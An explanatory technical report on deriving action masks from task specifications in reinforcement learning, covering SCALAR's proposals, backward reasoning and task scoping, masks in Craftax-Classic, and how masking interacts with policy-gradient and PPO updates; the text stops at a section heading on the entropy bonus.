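# Action masks derived from task specifications in reinforcement learning

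## What an action mask is and what has been proposed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a board game, the position of the pieces) and picks one action from a list. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A rule called the policy gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An action mask marks each action as allowed or excluded just before the draw, and the agent can draw only from the allowed ones.

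Masks are routine in games, where the rules usually forbid most moves. A less familiar kind of mask is derived from a specification, a formal description of the task, and excludes actions that the task never requires according to that description. For example, an agent whose task is to find a diamond has no evident need to make a sword, so a mask could exclude sword-making. In March 2026, the paper on SCALAR, a method that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, suggested that such masks could remove purposeless actions and guarantee that some behaviours never occur.

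### From scores to probabilities

An agent that chased only the next reward would play most games badly, so training aims at the return, the total reward over a whole run, or episode. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the goal as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the maximum episode length, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the episodes the policy might produce.

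The policy is usually a neural network. It takes in the state $s$ and puts out a score $z_a$ for each action $a$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose four actions each have a score of 1. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. If training raises the first score to 2, that action's probability rises to about 0.48 and the other three fall to about 0.17 each. Since $e^z$ is positive for every number $z$, no finite score gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so training can make an action very rare but not impossible.

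A mask can. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the mask allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it excludes it. The masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_j m(s,j)\,e^{z_j}}$$

Programmers usually get the same effect by replacing the excluded action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. In Huang and Ontañón's example of four actions with equal scores, excluding one gives the other three a probability of one third each and leaves the excluded action with a probability of virtually zero.

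A state-dependent mask excludes different actions in different states. Chess needs this kind of mask because the legal moves depend on the position. A static mask excludes the same actions in every state while the agent pursues a given goal.

### Why exclude an action at all

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), a paper on helping people make decisions, mentions in passing that masks leave out actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe". These three reasons require different kinds of knowledge to apply, and mistakes in applying them have different consequences.

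An invalid action is one that the rules make impossible or without effect in the current state. Huang and Ontañón give the example of Dota 2, a team battle game with 1,837,080 actions in total, where buying an item is invalid if the player doesn't have enough gold. Designers of game-playing agents were masking such actions well before anyone studied the practice closely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose network output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. Agents for real-time strategy games and for Dota 2 also used masks, which their designers usually described in only a few sentences. Such a mask requires only knowledge of the rules, and if the rules are right, it removes no action that would be useful to the agent.

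Unsafe actions are ones the agent can take but that could lead to harm. Excluding them requires knowing what each action leads to. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes masks that allow an action only after a check shows that every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. The check needs a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety, including the uncertainty. It must never allow an unsafe action, so it may reject some safe ones.

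A never-required action can be valid and harmless, but according to the specification, the agent can complete the task without it at no loss. Whether an action is never required depends on the goal. For example, making a sword may be unnecessary for finding a diamond but essential if the goal is to own a sword. If the specification is wrong, the mask may remove an action the agent needs.

Published definitions don't always separate these reasons. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid action as one that is both applicable and safe, so "invalid" covers walking into lava as well as descending stairs that aren't there. The paper does separate validity from optimality, stating that many valid actions are poor choices and that the agent has to discover which ones through experience. A mask for never-required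 actions weakens that separation because it uses a task description to fix in advance part of what the agent would otherwise have learned for itself.

### The test environment

SCALAR's experiments used Craftax, a fast reinforcement learning benchmark that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Craftax*. One of its two versions, Craftax-Classic, reimplements an earlier game called Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player explores grassland, forests and mountains, gathers materials, crafts tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. The game has 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting a diamond, and gives a reward the first time the player reaches each one in an episode.

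Craftax-Classic has 17 actions:

- doing nothing, and moving in four directions
- "do", an all-purpose interaction with whatever the player is facing
- sleeping
- placing a stone, a table, a furnace or a plant
- making a pickaxe or a sword, each in wood, stone or iron

The full Craftax adds eight dungeon floors below the surface and raises the number of actions to 43, including placing torches, casting spells, drinking potions and descending to the next floor. In both versions the player may attempt any action at any time, but if the prerequisites are missing, the action has no effect and one time step passes. Since doing nothing is already one of the available actions, a mask that removes invalid actions takes away no real option.

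The game also runs quickly. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent for a billion steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so experiments in the game with any kind of mask take little compute.

### How SCALAR works

The hard part of Craftax-Classic is collecting a diamond. The player needs wood to make a table and a first pickaxe, and uses that pickaxe to mine stone. The player then needs a furnace, coal and iron to make an iron pickaxe, which is the only tool that can mine a diamond. An agent that acts more or less at random will rarely complete all these steps.

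SCALAR cuts the chain into skills, short behaviours that each have a stated goal. A language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) reads a tutorial for the game and a list of facts the program can track, mainly the contents of the inventory and the achievements so far. It uses these to write a specification for each skill, stating what the player must have before starting, what the skill uses up, and what it yields. In one example, making an iron pickaxe requires two pieces of wood, one piece of iron and a nearby crafting table. The language model also writes code that rewards progress on each skill and detects when the skill is complete.

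A planner then works backwards from the goal to find an order in which each skill comes after those it depends on. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for each skill. The policies share the lower layers of one network but have separate upper layers. Once a skill succeeds in 30% of attempts, training moves on to the next. The language model is not used while the policies are training or choosing actions, which kept its total cost across the reported experiments to $2.83.

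The specifications are often wrong at first, and much of the method is devoted to correcting them. When a skill begins to succeed, the language model uses ten successful runs to correct its figures. For the diamond, it first specified 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR can also save the game state where one skill ends and another begins, so that training a late skill doesn't require replaying all the earlier ones.

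An earlier version, *SCALAR*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, collected a diamond in 86.3% of episodes of Crafter. The March 2026 version collected one in 88.2% of episodes of Craftax-Classic, against 46.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tested. In the full game it reached the second dungeon floor, the Gnomish Mines, in 9.1% of episodes, and none of the ordinary agents reached it. So the specifications are good enough to organise learning. They may still not be good enough to decide which actions to forbid, because leaving a needed action off the list may stop the agent altogether, whereas setting a requirement too high only wastes time.

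### The two suggestions

Both suggestions about masking appear among the limitations and ideas for future work in Appendix B.5 of the March 2026 paper, and each is only a few lines long.

One proposal concerns spurious actions, which a trained policy still takes although they serve no purpose in the task. For example, SCALAR's agents sometimes placed torches on floors where the torches had no benefit. SCALAR attributes this to the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also leads the policy to keep taking useless actions. SCALAR suggests that masks based on the skill specifications could eliminate this behaviour entirely.

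The other is about safety. If a specification indicates which actions a skill never requires, masking them in training would keep the policy from learning them. The team write that this could guarantee that certain behaviours cannot occur, "even under distributional shift". Distributional shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use, such as new states, changed dynamics, different observations or another task.

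The paper reports no experiment on either suggestion and doesn't explain how to derive a mask from a specification. That step isn't trivial, because SCALAR's specifications list wood, iron and achievements but have no field for actions. Someone still has to work out which of the 17 or 43 actions could ever help to obtain those items or achievements.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the first suggestion. A language model divides a task into subtasks and writes two masks for each, one for approaching an object and one for handling it. In a small grid world with locked doors, the agent has seven actions. It may only turn or move forward on its way to a door, and only turn or operate the door once next to it. Across five families of tasks, agents trained with these masks learned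 more efficiently and succeeded more often than agents with the same rewards and no masks. The masks are state-dependent, since they switch when the agent comes near the object. The language model picks the actions directly instead of deriving them from preconditions and effects. A solver checks the logic that decides when a subtask is complete and when the agent is near its object, but it does not check whether a mask leaves out an action the agent will need.

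SCALAR's two suggestions are easier to assess as four claims:

1. An agent learns faster when a mask excludes the actions its task never requires.
2. The trained agent takes no spurious actions.
3. The mask guarantees that certain behaviours cannot occur.
4. The guarantee still holds when conditions change.

The claim about speed rests on the phrase "beyond efficiency" in the appendix, and comparison with games such as Dota 2 could lead readers to expect too much of it. Removing the three sword-making actions from Craftax-Classic leaves 14 of 17 actions, a much smaller cut than a mask makes in Dota 2. An agent without materials can't make a sword anyway, so a mask for invalid actions would already exclude sword-making much of the time. The task-derived mask adds a benefit only when the agent could make a sword and would otherwise use its wood on one.

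The second claim is true almost by definition for any action the mask excludes, provided that the mask stays on after training. But the word "entirely" makes the claim broader than that, and no static mask can remove the purposeless use of an action the task requires. For example, an agent hunting diamonds must be able to walk, so it can also walk in circles.

Guarantees raise a similar difficulty, because a mask excludes actions, while the suggestion is about behaviours. In Craftax-Classic the agent uses the same "do" action to fell a tree and to strike a cow, so a static mask can't forbid one and permit the other. A state-dependent mask could, if there were a reliable way to detect what the agent is facing. Detecting this requires a labelling function, which is a program or model that turns raw observations into the facts used in a specification.

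The fourth claim is the boldest, and it seems most plausible for static masks. A static mask doesn't depend on the current state, so unfamiliar surroundings can't change which actions it excludes. A state-dependent mask is only as reliable as its labelling function, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. But a mask that holds under any conditions will still exclude an action that has become necessary. SCALAR's tests with altered crafting recipes, and its failures where the language model had left out a requirement, suggest that this is a practical concern.

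## Working out which actions a task never requires

SCALAR specifies skills by their preconditions and effects, an approach that goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. Planning researchers have a simple procedure for finding the actions that could contribute to a goal described this way, and the remaining actions can be masked.

### Working backwards from the goal

The procedure has five steps:

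1. List the facts that make up the goal. These are the first needed facts.
2. Keep every action that can make a needed fact true.
3. Add the preconditions of the kept actions to the needed facts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new facts appear.
5. Exclude all the other actions.

Suppose a household robot has to make tea. Brewing tea requires hot water and a tea bag, so the procedure keeps the actions "boil the kettle" and "fetch a tea bag". Boiling requires a full kettle, so it also keeps "fill the kettle". These actions have no other requirements, so the procedure excludes "vacuum" and "feed the cat".

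In symbols, let $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ be the facts that action $a$ requires, $\mathrm{eff}(a)$ the facts it makes true, and $F_0$ the facts in the goal. Each round computes

$$A_i = \{a : \mathrm{eff}(a) \cap F_i \neq \emptyset\}, \qquad F_{i+1} = F_i \cup \bigcup_{a \in A_i} \mathrm{pre}(a)$$

and the procedure stops when $F_{i+1} = F_i$. The mask then excludes every action outside $A_i$.

These exclusions are safe. Suppose a plan ends with tea and includes some vacuuming. Vacuuming makes no needed fact true, so nothing later in the plan depends on it, and the plan still works without it. The same is true of every other excluded action, so the mask can remove all of them at once. If no action has a negative cost, the shorter plan is at least as good as the longer one.

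The argument holds only if the lists of preconditions and effects are complete. If feeding the cat is the only way to get it off the kettle, the robot can't make tea without feeding the cat. The procedure will wrongly classify feeding the cat as unnecessary unless someone has listed "no cat on the kettle" as both a precondition of filling the kettle and an effect of feeding the cat.

SCALAR already traces backwards like this, but from skill to skill. To get a mask, someone would have to write preconditions and effects for the game's individual actions, or find out which actions each skill uses. SCALAR collects some data that would help with the second option, because the language model receives a count of how often the agent took each action when it reviews successful runs of a skill. An action that never occurs in those runs is a candidate for exclusion, although ten runs can't establish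 that no run will ever need it. The counts will also include some useless actions that the agent took during those runs.

The procedure uses the kinds of things a task requires and ignores the amounts. If SCALAR's language model overestimates the wood a task needs, the mask stays the same, because wood is a needed fact either way. The mask does change if the model leaves out a requirement altogether. SCALAR's prompts reduce that risk somewhat by telling the model to list recommended requirements as well as necessary ones, and to keep each tool on the list unless a successful run proves that the agent didn't need it. Extra requirements make the mask exclude fewer actions than it could, which is usually less harmful than leaving out a requirement.

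### Two doors to one room

Suppose a room has two doors, equally far away, and the task is to get inside. The agent can do without either door at no loss, because it can use the other. Using the left door and using the right door therefore both meet the definition of a never-required action, but a mask that excludes both makes the task impossible.

So a mask builder can't test actions one at a time and add up the results. Let $C(X)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan that uses none of the actions in the set $X$. For the two doors,

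$$C(\{\text{left}\}) = C(\{\text{right}\}) = C(\emptyset), \qquad C(\{\text{left}, \text{right}\}) = \infty$$

A mask that excludes the set $X$ is harmless when $C(X) = C(\emptyset)$ for the whole set. Checking each action separately does not establish this. A language model that chooses the mask by answering, for each action, whether the task requires it could therefore answer every question correctly and still produce a useless mask.

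Backward reasoning avoids the problem by keeping every action that could contribute to the task, even if it isn't necessary. Both doors lead into the room, so both stay available. The mask therefore allows every alternative route, even when one would be enough. A more aggressive method could remove unnecessary actions one at a time, testing each with the earlier ones already gone. That leaves one door open, but which one depends on the order of testing.

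SCALAR's specifications can't easily represent alternatives. Its requirements can't contain "or", and it discards a proposed skill if existing skills already achieve the same effects. Once its library has a skill for entering by the left door, it discards one for entering by the right. A mask built from that library would exclude the right door. The task would still be possible, but the agent would lose a route only because the language model proposed the other one first.

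### Task scoping

Backward reasoning ignores the agent's starting state. If the kettle is already full, the robot doesn't need the tap, but the procedure keeps it anyway. In *Task Scoping*, Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020) use the starting state to exclude more actions, and prove that this never removes the agent's best plan. They designed the method to speed up planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and didn't apply it to learning agents.

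The running example is a playroom. The agent controls an eye, a hand and a marker, and can use a thermostat, a light switch, a green button, a red button, a ball and a bell. The goal is to frighten a monkey by throwing the ball at the bell, which works only while music is playing. The green button starts the music and the red button stops it, but both work only when the lights are on. The thermostat affects only the temperature.

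The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Treat the goal as the only relevant fact.
2. Discard every action that changes no relevant fact. If several remaining actions change the relevant facts in the same way, merge them, and record anything else they change as a side effect.
3. Split the remaining preconditions into separate conditions. Ignore a condition if it is true at the start and no remaining action can disturb it. Otherwise, add the facts it mentions to the relevant ones.
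4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new facts become relevant.

The algorithm merges actions whose differences don't matter to the task. For example, the agent can move its hand north through empty space, or move it north and knock the thermostat on the way. These are the same action for the monkey task, so the algorithm merges them and ignores where the thermostat is.

Throwing the ball requires music, but if the music is already playing, that condition is true at the start. The red button could stop the music, but the algorithm has already discarded it because pressing it changes no relevant fact. The algorithm therefore removes both buttons and the light switch. If the room starts out silent, the music becomes relevant, so the algorithm keeps the buttons. This makes the lights relevant, so it keeps the switch too.

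Kumar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of irrelevance. The temperature is trivially irrelevant, meaning it doesn't matter from any starting state. The lights and the music are conditionally irrelevant, meaning they don't matter from this starting state but could matter from another. A static mask, used in every episode, can safely exclude the thermostat, but it can exclude the light switch only if every episode starts with the music on. Otherwise the mask has to be recomputed for each starting state.

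A skill usually starts with its preconditions already in place, so it often doesn't need the actions that establish them. In the main text of the SCALAR paper, the specification for making an iron pickaxe requires that the player has already placed a table and a furnace. Scoping that specification would exclude placing a table. However, SCALAR's planner treats being near a table as a condition that lapses when the player walks away, and replaces it with a requirement for enough wood to build a new one. Under this version, the mask has to leave "place table" available if the skill can start with spare wood and no table nearby.

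### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that the reduced problem their algorithm returns is sound and what they call optimality-complete. Soundness means that any plan for the reduced problem also works in the original one, and that the relevant facts take the same values along the way. Optimality-completeness means that if the original problem has a solution, the planner can obtain an optimal one from the reduced problem.

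The proof of the second property resembles the argument about vacuuming. It starts with any working plan and replaces every action that changes no relevant fact with doing nothing. The ignored conditions were true at the start, and none of the remaining actions can make them false, so the remaining actions still work. Since the proof replaces all the discarded actions together, it also rules out the mistake with the two doors.

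The theorems assume that each action has a single known outcome in any given state, that the starting state is known, and that the model contains every precondition and effect that matters. They also assume that costs are never negative and that the ignored conditions stay true unless the agent changes them.

Craftax-Classic breaks some of these assumptions. Zombies appear at random, cows wander, and the player gets hungry whatever it does. Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework that allows random outcomes. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier short paper that sketched task scoping in a version of this framework, but it had no guarantees or experiments. Scoping a simplified, deterministic description of Craftax would still give a list of exclusions, but the proof would apply only to the simplified game. Whether the list is safe in the real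 game would depend on what the simplification left out.

### How much scoping removes

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on several planning problems, including a simplified Minecraft with 29 actions. They defined three tasks in it and timed the ENHSP-2020 planner with and without scoping. The times with scoping include the time spent on scoping itself.

| Task | Actions left (of 29) | Time without scoping | Time with scoping | Speed-up |
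|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye wool blue | 11 | 168 s | 5.14 s | about 33 times |
| Craft planks | 13 | 16.0 s | 8.18 s | about 2 times |
| Build a blue bed | 16 | 3,450 s | 212 s | about 16 times |

The paper's headline planning speedup of more than 30 times comes from the wool task alone, and a mask shouldn't be expected to speed up learning by the same factor. Scoping removes facts as well as actions, and in the wool task it cut the number of possible states from about $10^{135}$ to about $10^{25}$. A mask removes only actions, so the policy still receives observations full of irrelevant detail.

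The gains from scoping depend heavily on how much irrelevant material the problem contains. Kumar and colleagues tried five standard planning domains and had to add irrelevant material to four of them, because the originals contained too little for pruning to make much difference. In the fifth, scoping removed nothing. On one delivery problem, scoping took more time than it saved.

Hill, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MinePlanner*, report a much less encouraging result from another version of Minecraft. They applied task scoping to tasks that the same family of planner had failed to solve in reasonable time. Scoping removed no objects and no actions outright. It removed about 1,009 grounded actions (actions with the particular blocks and positions filled in) per task on average, but this made no difference to planning time. The hardest tasks, which contain the most irrelevant objects, were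 too large for the scoping algorithm to process.

The way their model describes walking probably explains much of this. A player can step forward only if there is a block to stand on and no block in the way, so the position of almost any block could affect walking, and nearly every task involves walking. Scoping can remove a thermostat that affects nothing else, but it can remove much less when every object is a possible obstacle.

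The amount of computation should be manageable for Craftax, since it grows roughly with the number of facts multiplied by the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of possible states. Writing an accurate model of the game would take far more effort.

### Choosing a list for each subtask

People who build agents out of subtasks have often written the action lists by hand instead of deriving them. Thomas Dietterich made such lists part of the definition of a subtask in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). In MAXQ, a subtask has a condition that ends it, a set of actions the agent may use during it, and an extra reward that applies only while the agent is learning it.

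Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. The taxi has six actions: it can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or put one down. The programmer divides the job like this:

| Subtask | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| Navigate to a marked square | north, south, east, west |
| Get the passenger | navigate, pick up |
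| Deliver the passenger | navigate, put down |
| Whole trip | get, deliver |

The taxi can't put its passenger down while navigating, because the programmer has excluded two of the six actions from the navigation skill. In this report's terms, the skill has a static mask.

Such lists are easy to write for a taxi, but judging actions one subtask at a time has a drawback. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room with two exits and then reach a goal in the next room. If leaving the room is a separate subtask, the robot learns to take the nearest exit, even from places where the other exit would make the whole journey shorter. Similarly, an action that makes no difference to the current subtask may make a later one easier, so a claim that excluding an action does no harm has to hold for the whole task.

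SCALAR handles this problem during training by letting rewards from later skills count towards earlier ones. For example, an agent collecting iron learns not to finish in poor health next to a monster, although its specification mentions only the iron. A mask computed from that specification would not be corrected in this way.

### Masks written by a language model

Potteiger and colleagues use a language model in place of the programmer. Their masks are part of a behaviour tree, which checks a series of conditions at every step to select what the agent should do. For each subtask, the language model writes one formula for when the subtask is complete and another for when the agent is near the relevant object. When the second formula becomes true, the mask for handling the object replaces the mask for approaching it.

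In the LockedRoom task, the agent has to open the door of the room where a key lies, pick up the key, unlock another door and reach a goal. For the first subtask, the approach mask is {left, right, forward}, and the mask switches to {left, right, toggle} when the agent is one square from the door. If the agent moves away again, the tree goes back to the approach mask. The tree can also return to an earlier subtask, so an agent that drops the key can pick it up again.

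A solver, a program that searches for cases in which a logical formula fails, runs five checks on the two formulas, using a model of the environment:

- Whenever the whole task is complete, the subtask must have been complete at some point.
- The completion formula must not be true in every run.
- The agent must have been near the object just before completing the subtask.
- The nearness formula must not be true in every run.
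- There must be runs in which completed subtasks stay complete until the task is done.

These checks caught mistakes. For example, the language model at first defined the door-opening subtask as complete when the door was open. But when the agent stood in the doorway, it hid the door from view, so the door no longer registered as open and the subtask became incomplete again. The solver detected the error, and the language model corrected the formula to cover a hidden door.

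None of these checks covers the masks themselves. If the language model had left "toggle" out of the door mask, every check would still have passed, and the agent could never have opened the door. The solver does help ensure that the mask switches at the right moment.

Training provides a rough check. If the mask removes an action the task requires, such as opening a door, the agent will never succeed, and someone will presumably notice. Training is less likely to expose a mask that only rules out a better way of doing the task, a limitation that Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge.

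A check on the masks is not hard to state: from every state in which a subtask can begin, some sequence of allowed actions must complete it. If $\eta_t$ is the set of actions allowed at step $t$, $\psi$ is the completion formula and $H$ is the number of steps considered, this becomes

$$\forall s_0 \;\; \exists\, a_0 \in \eta_0, \ldots, a_{H-1} \in \eta_{H-1} : \;\; \psi \text{ holds by step } H$$

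The same kind of solver could try to check that a mask leaves the task possible, using the same model of the environment. This would be harder than checking a formula for counterexamples, because the solver would need to show that a plan exists for every starting state. The solver in the paper looked only 25 steps ahead, while a LockedRoom episode can last 190. A mask that passed the check might still force the agent to take a longer route.

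When no model of the environment is available, Potteiger and colleagues suggest recording which actions an expert takes during each stage and giving those to the language model as a first draft of the masks. This makes the masks less likely to exclude an essential action. The draft will also reflect the expert's habits, so if the expert always uses the left door, the draft will exclude the right door.

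### Seventeen actions and a diamond

Craftax-Classic is small enough to work through by hand. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), the paper that introduced the original Crafter, lists the conditions under which each of the 17 actions works. Starting from the goal of having a diamond, backward reasoning goes like this:

1. A diamond comes from using "do" while facing one, with an iron pickaxe in the inventory. Getting to the diamond takes the four movement actions.
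2. Making an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby.
3. Wood, coal and iron all come from "do". The table comes from "place table", which requires wood, and the furnace from "place furnace", which requires stone.
4. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone or coal requires a wooden one. Making either pickaxe requires a table nearby and materials already on the list.

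No new facts appear after that. The procedure keeps ten actions: the four moves, "do", placing a table, placing a furnace and making the three pickaxes. It excludes the other seven.

| Excluded action | What it requires | What else it could be good for |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wood, stone or iron sword (three actions) | a table nearby and materials; also a furnace for iron | hitting monsters harder |
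| Place a plant | a sapling | food, once the plant is ripe |
| Place a stone | a stone | blocking monsters, crossing water |
| Sleep | energy below its maximum | restoring energy |
| Do nothing | nothing | waiting |

Separate masks for each skill would exclude more actions. Collecting wood takes only the four moves and "do", so a mask for that skill could remove 12 of the 17 actions. Zabounidis and colleagues report that only five to eight actions are valid in a typical state of Craftax-Classic, so a state-dependent mask for invalid actions generally leaves fewer than the ten that remain here.

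Excluding "do nothing" has hardly any effect, because an agent that wants to wait can try to make a pickaxe out of thin air.

A mask derived from the recipes for a diamond removes sleep, because the recipes never mention it, but a player who never sleeps runs out of energy and starts to lose health. The instructions in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, show that the all-purpose "do" action happens to cover drinking as well. The agent needs "do" to mine, so it can still drink and kill cows for food. If drinking were a separate action, the mask would remove it too.

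If a mask had removed the sleep action, SCALAR's method for repairing specifications might not restore it. When a skill succeeds in less than 2% of attempts, the language model looks at failed runs and adds missing requirements. The prompt rules out adding survival achievements such as waking up, because the planner would carry out each one only once and the agent has to keep repeating them. It calls for useful items instead, and its first example is a wooden sword. If the agent was dying of exhaustion, this procedure would tend to restore sword-making and leave sleep excluded.

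A more principled repair is to put survival into the specification. Every action requires the player to be alive. The player starts alive, so task scoping could ignore this condition if nothing threatened it. Nothing does in Hill and colleagues' Minecraft, where the example actions all require a living agent, but there are no other creatures and none of the listed actions harms the agent. In Craftax-Classic, hunger, thirst, tiredness and monsters all reduce health, so staying alive becomes relevant, as does everything that affects it. The mask then rightly allows sleep again. It also allows making swords, which help against zombies; planting, because ripe plants are food; and placing stones, which keep monsters out. The only action still excluded is doing nothing, and excluding it hardly matters.

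The procedure thus lists too many actions if the specification covers only the recipes, and almost none if it covers survival properly. To exclude swords and planting but keep sleep, someone has to judge that the agent can survive well enough without swords or planting. Backward reasoning can't supply that judgement because it doesn't measure how much an action helps. SCALAR's agents almost never made a sword, while most of the ordinary agents made swords in over 80% of episodes and still found fewer diamonds. An agent can evidently do without swords in this task, but it is less clear whether it could do so at no loss, since nobody has tested the same agent with and without them.

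## How a mask changes the learning algorithm

A mask affects training as well as the choice of actions. The algorithm learns from the probabilities the policy gave to the actions it took, and the mask changes those probabilities. Accounting for this takes a few lines of code, but an agent can appear to run normally even when those lines are wrong.

### The gradient of a masked policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the algorithm moves them in the direction of

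$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases.

Huang and Ontañón calculate this gradient for their example of four actions with equal scores, where the parameters are simply the scores themselves. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. For softmax, the gradient raises the score of the chosen action by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other score by that action's own probability. Excluding the third action changes the numbers as follows:

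| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (excluded) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability, masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient, masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the excluded action's score with a constant, so changing the original score no longer changes any probability, and the gradient with respect to that score is exactly zero.

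The masked gradient is the true gradient of the masked policy's return, even though the mask comes from outside the network. Huang and Ontañón prove this by noting that, in any given state, the mask either leaves each score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is softmax, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires of the policy.

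The proof doesn't show that the masked policy can do the task well. If the mask excludes an action the agent needs, the algorithm will correctly search for the best policy that doesn't use that action. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) point out in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that learning with a known mask is statistically the same problem as ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment with fewer actions.

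A programmer could get the same result as a static mask by deleting the excluded actions from the network's output. An agent learning to collect wood in Craftax-Classic would then have five outputs instead of 17. Programmers usually keep the full list and mask it because graphics processors work best on arrays of a fixed size, and because one network can then serve skills with different masks. The network still computes scores for the excluded actions, but training doesn't adjust them directly, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

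### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A programmer might apply the mask when the agent picks an action but leave the update unchanged. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The agent never takes an excluded action, so nothing looks wrong in its behavior.

In the four-action example, every action earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. With correct masking, the updates cancel out over many draws. With naive masking, the agent draws one of the three allowed actions but uses the unmasked gradient. The average update then raises each allowed action's score by about 0.08 and lowers the excluded action's score by 0.25, even though the agent can't take that action.

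Most modern algorithms reduce this drift by replacing the return with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. If the advantages were exact, the drift would average zero and the naive update would point in the right direction on average. In practice, the advantages are noisy estimates. The algorithms also take several update steps on the same data, during which the naive and correct versions can move apart.

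Huang and Ontañón compared the two versions in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. The agent had to gather resources and bring them to its base, and it earned a reward of 1 for each pick-up and each delivery. They trained every agent for 500,000 steps and recorded how much of that training each one needed to reach an average return of 40 over its last ten episodes.

| Map size | Correct masking | Naive masking |
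|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| 10 × 10 | 11.13% | 13.97% |
| 16 × 16 | 11.47% | 30.59% |
| 24 × 24 | 18.38% | 49.14% |

Both versions found their first reward almost immediately on every map, which makes sense because they choose actions in the same way. The gap between them appeared afterwards, when the agents had to learn from that reward. The naive agents' policies also changed much more from one update to the next, which Huang and Ontañón expect would cause trouble on harder tasks.

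On the smallest map, naive masking earned a higher average return than correct masking, 59.61 against 40, because the agent learned to cross the map and gather extra resources. On the largest map, its return was slightly lower, at 38.5 against 40. These averages come from only four runs, so the higher score on the small map may be luck. The slowdown on larger maps is more convincing because it fits the way the update works.

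### Saving the mask with each sample

Huang and Ontañón used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and then takes several update steps on it. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

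PPO limits how far each batch can change the policy. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm stops pushing it further in the same direction.

Both probabilities in PPO's ratio must use the same mask. Suppose the program records the masked probability of 0.33 when the agent acts but later recomputes it without the mask and gets 0.25. The ratio is then 0.75 before any learning has happened. If the action turned out badly, PPO makes no correction, because a ratio that low normally means the action has already become much less likely. The error grows with the number of excluded actions. With five of 17 actions allowed and all scores equal, the ratio would start at about 0.29.

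The usual remedy is to save the mask with each observation and action. SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, an open-source version of PPO with masking, does this and uses the saved mask in every update. According to a comment in the code, the ratio should be one at the first iteration, which programmers can easily test. Saving the mask is especially important when it depends on something outside the observation, such as which skill is running.

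Developers of language models have run into the same problem. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and programs often let it choose only from the most probable ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that applying this restriction while generating text, but not during the update, destabilises training. DeepSeek solved this by saving the list of permitted tokens at each step and applying it again during the update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same fix, but its own experiments avoid the problem more simply by leaving the tokens unrestricted, which isn't an option for someone who needs to keep the mask.

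### The entropy bonus
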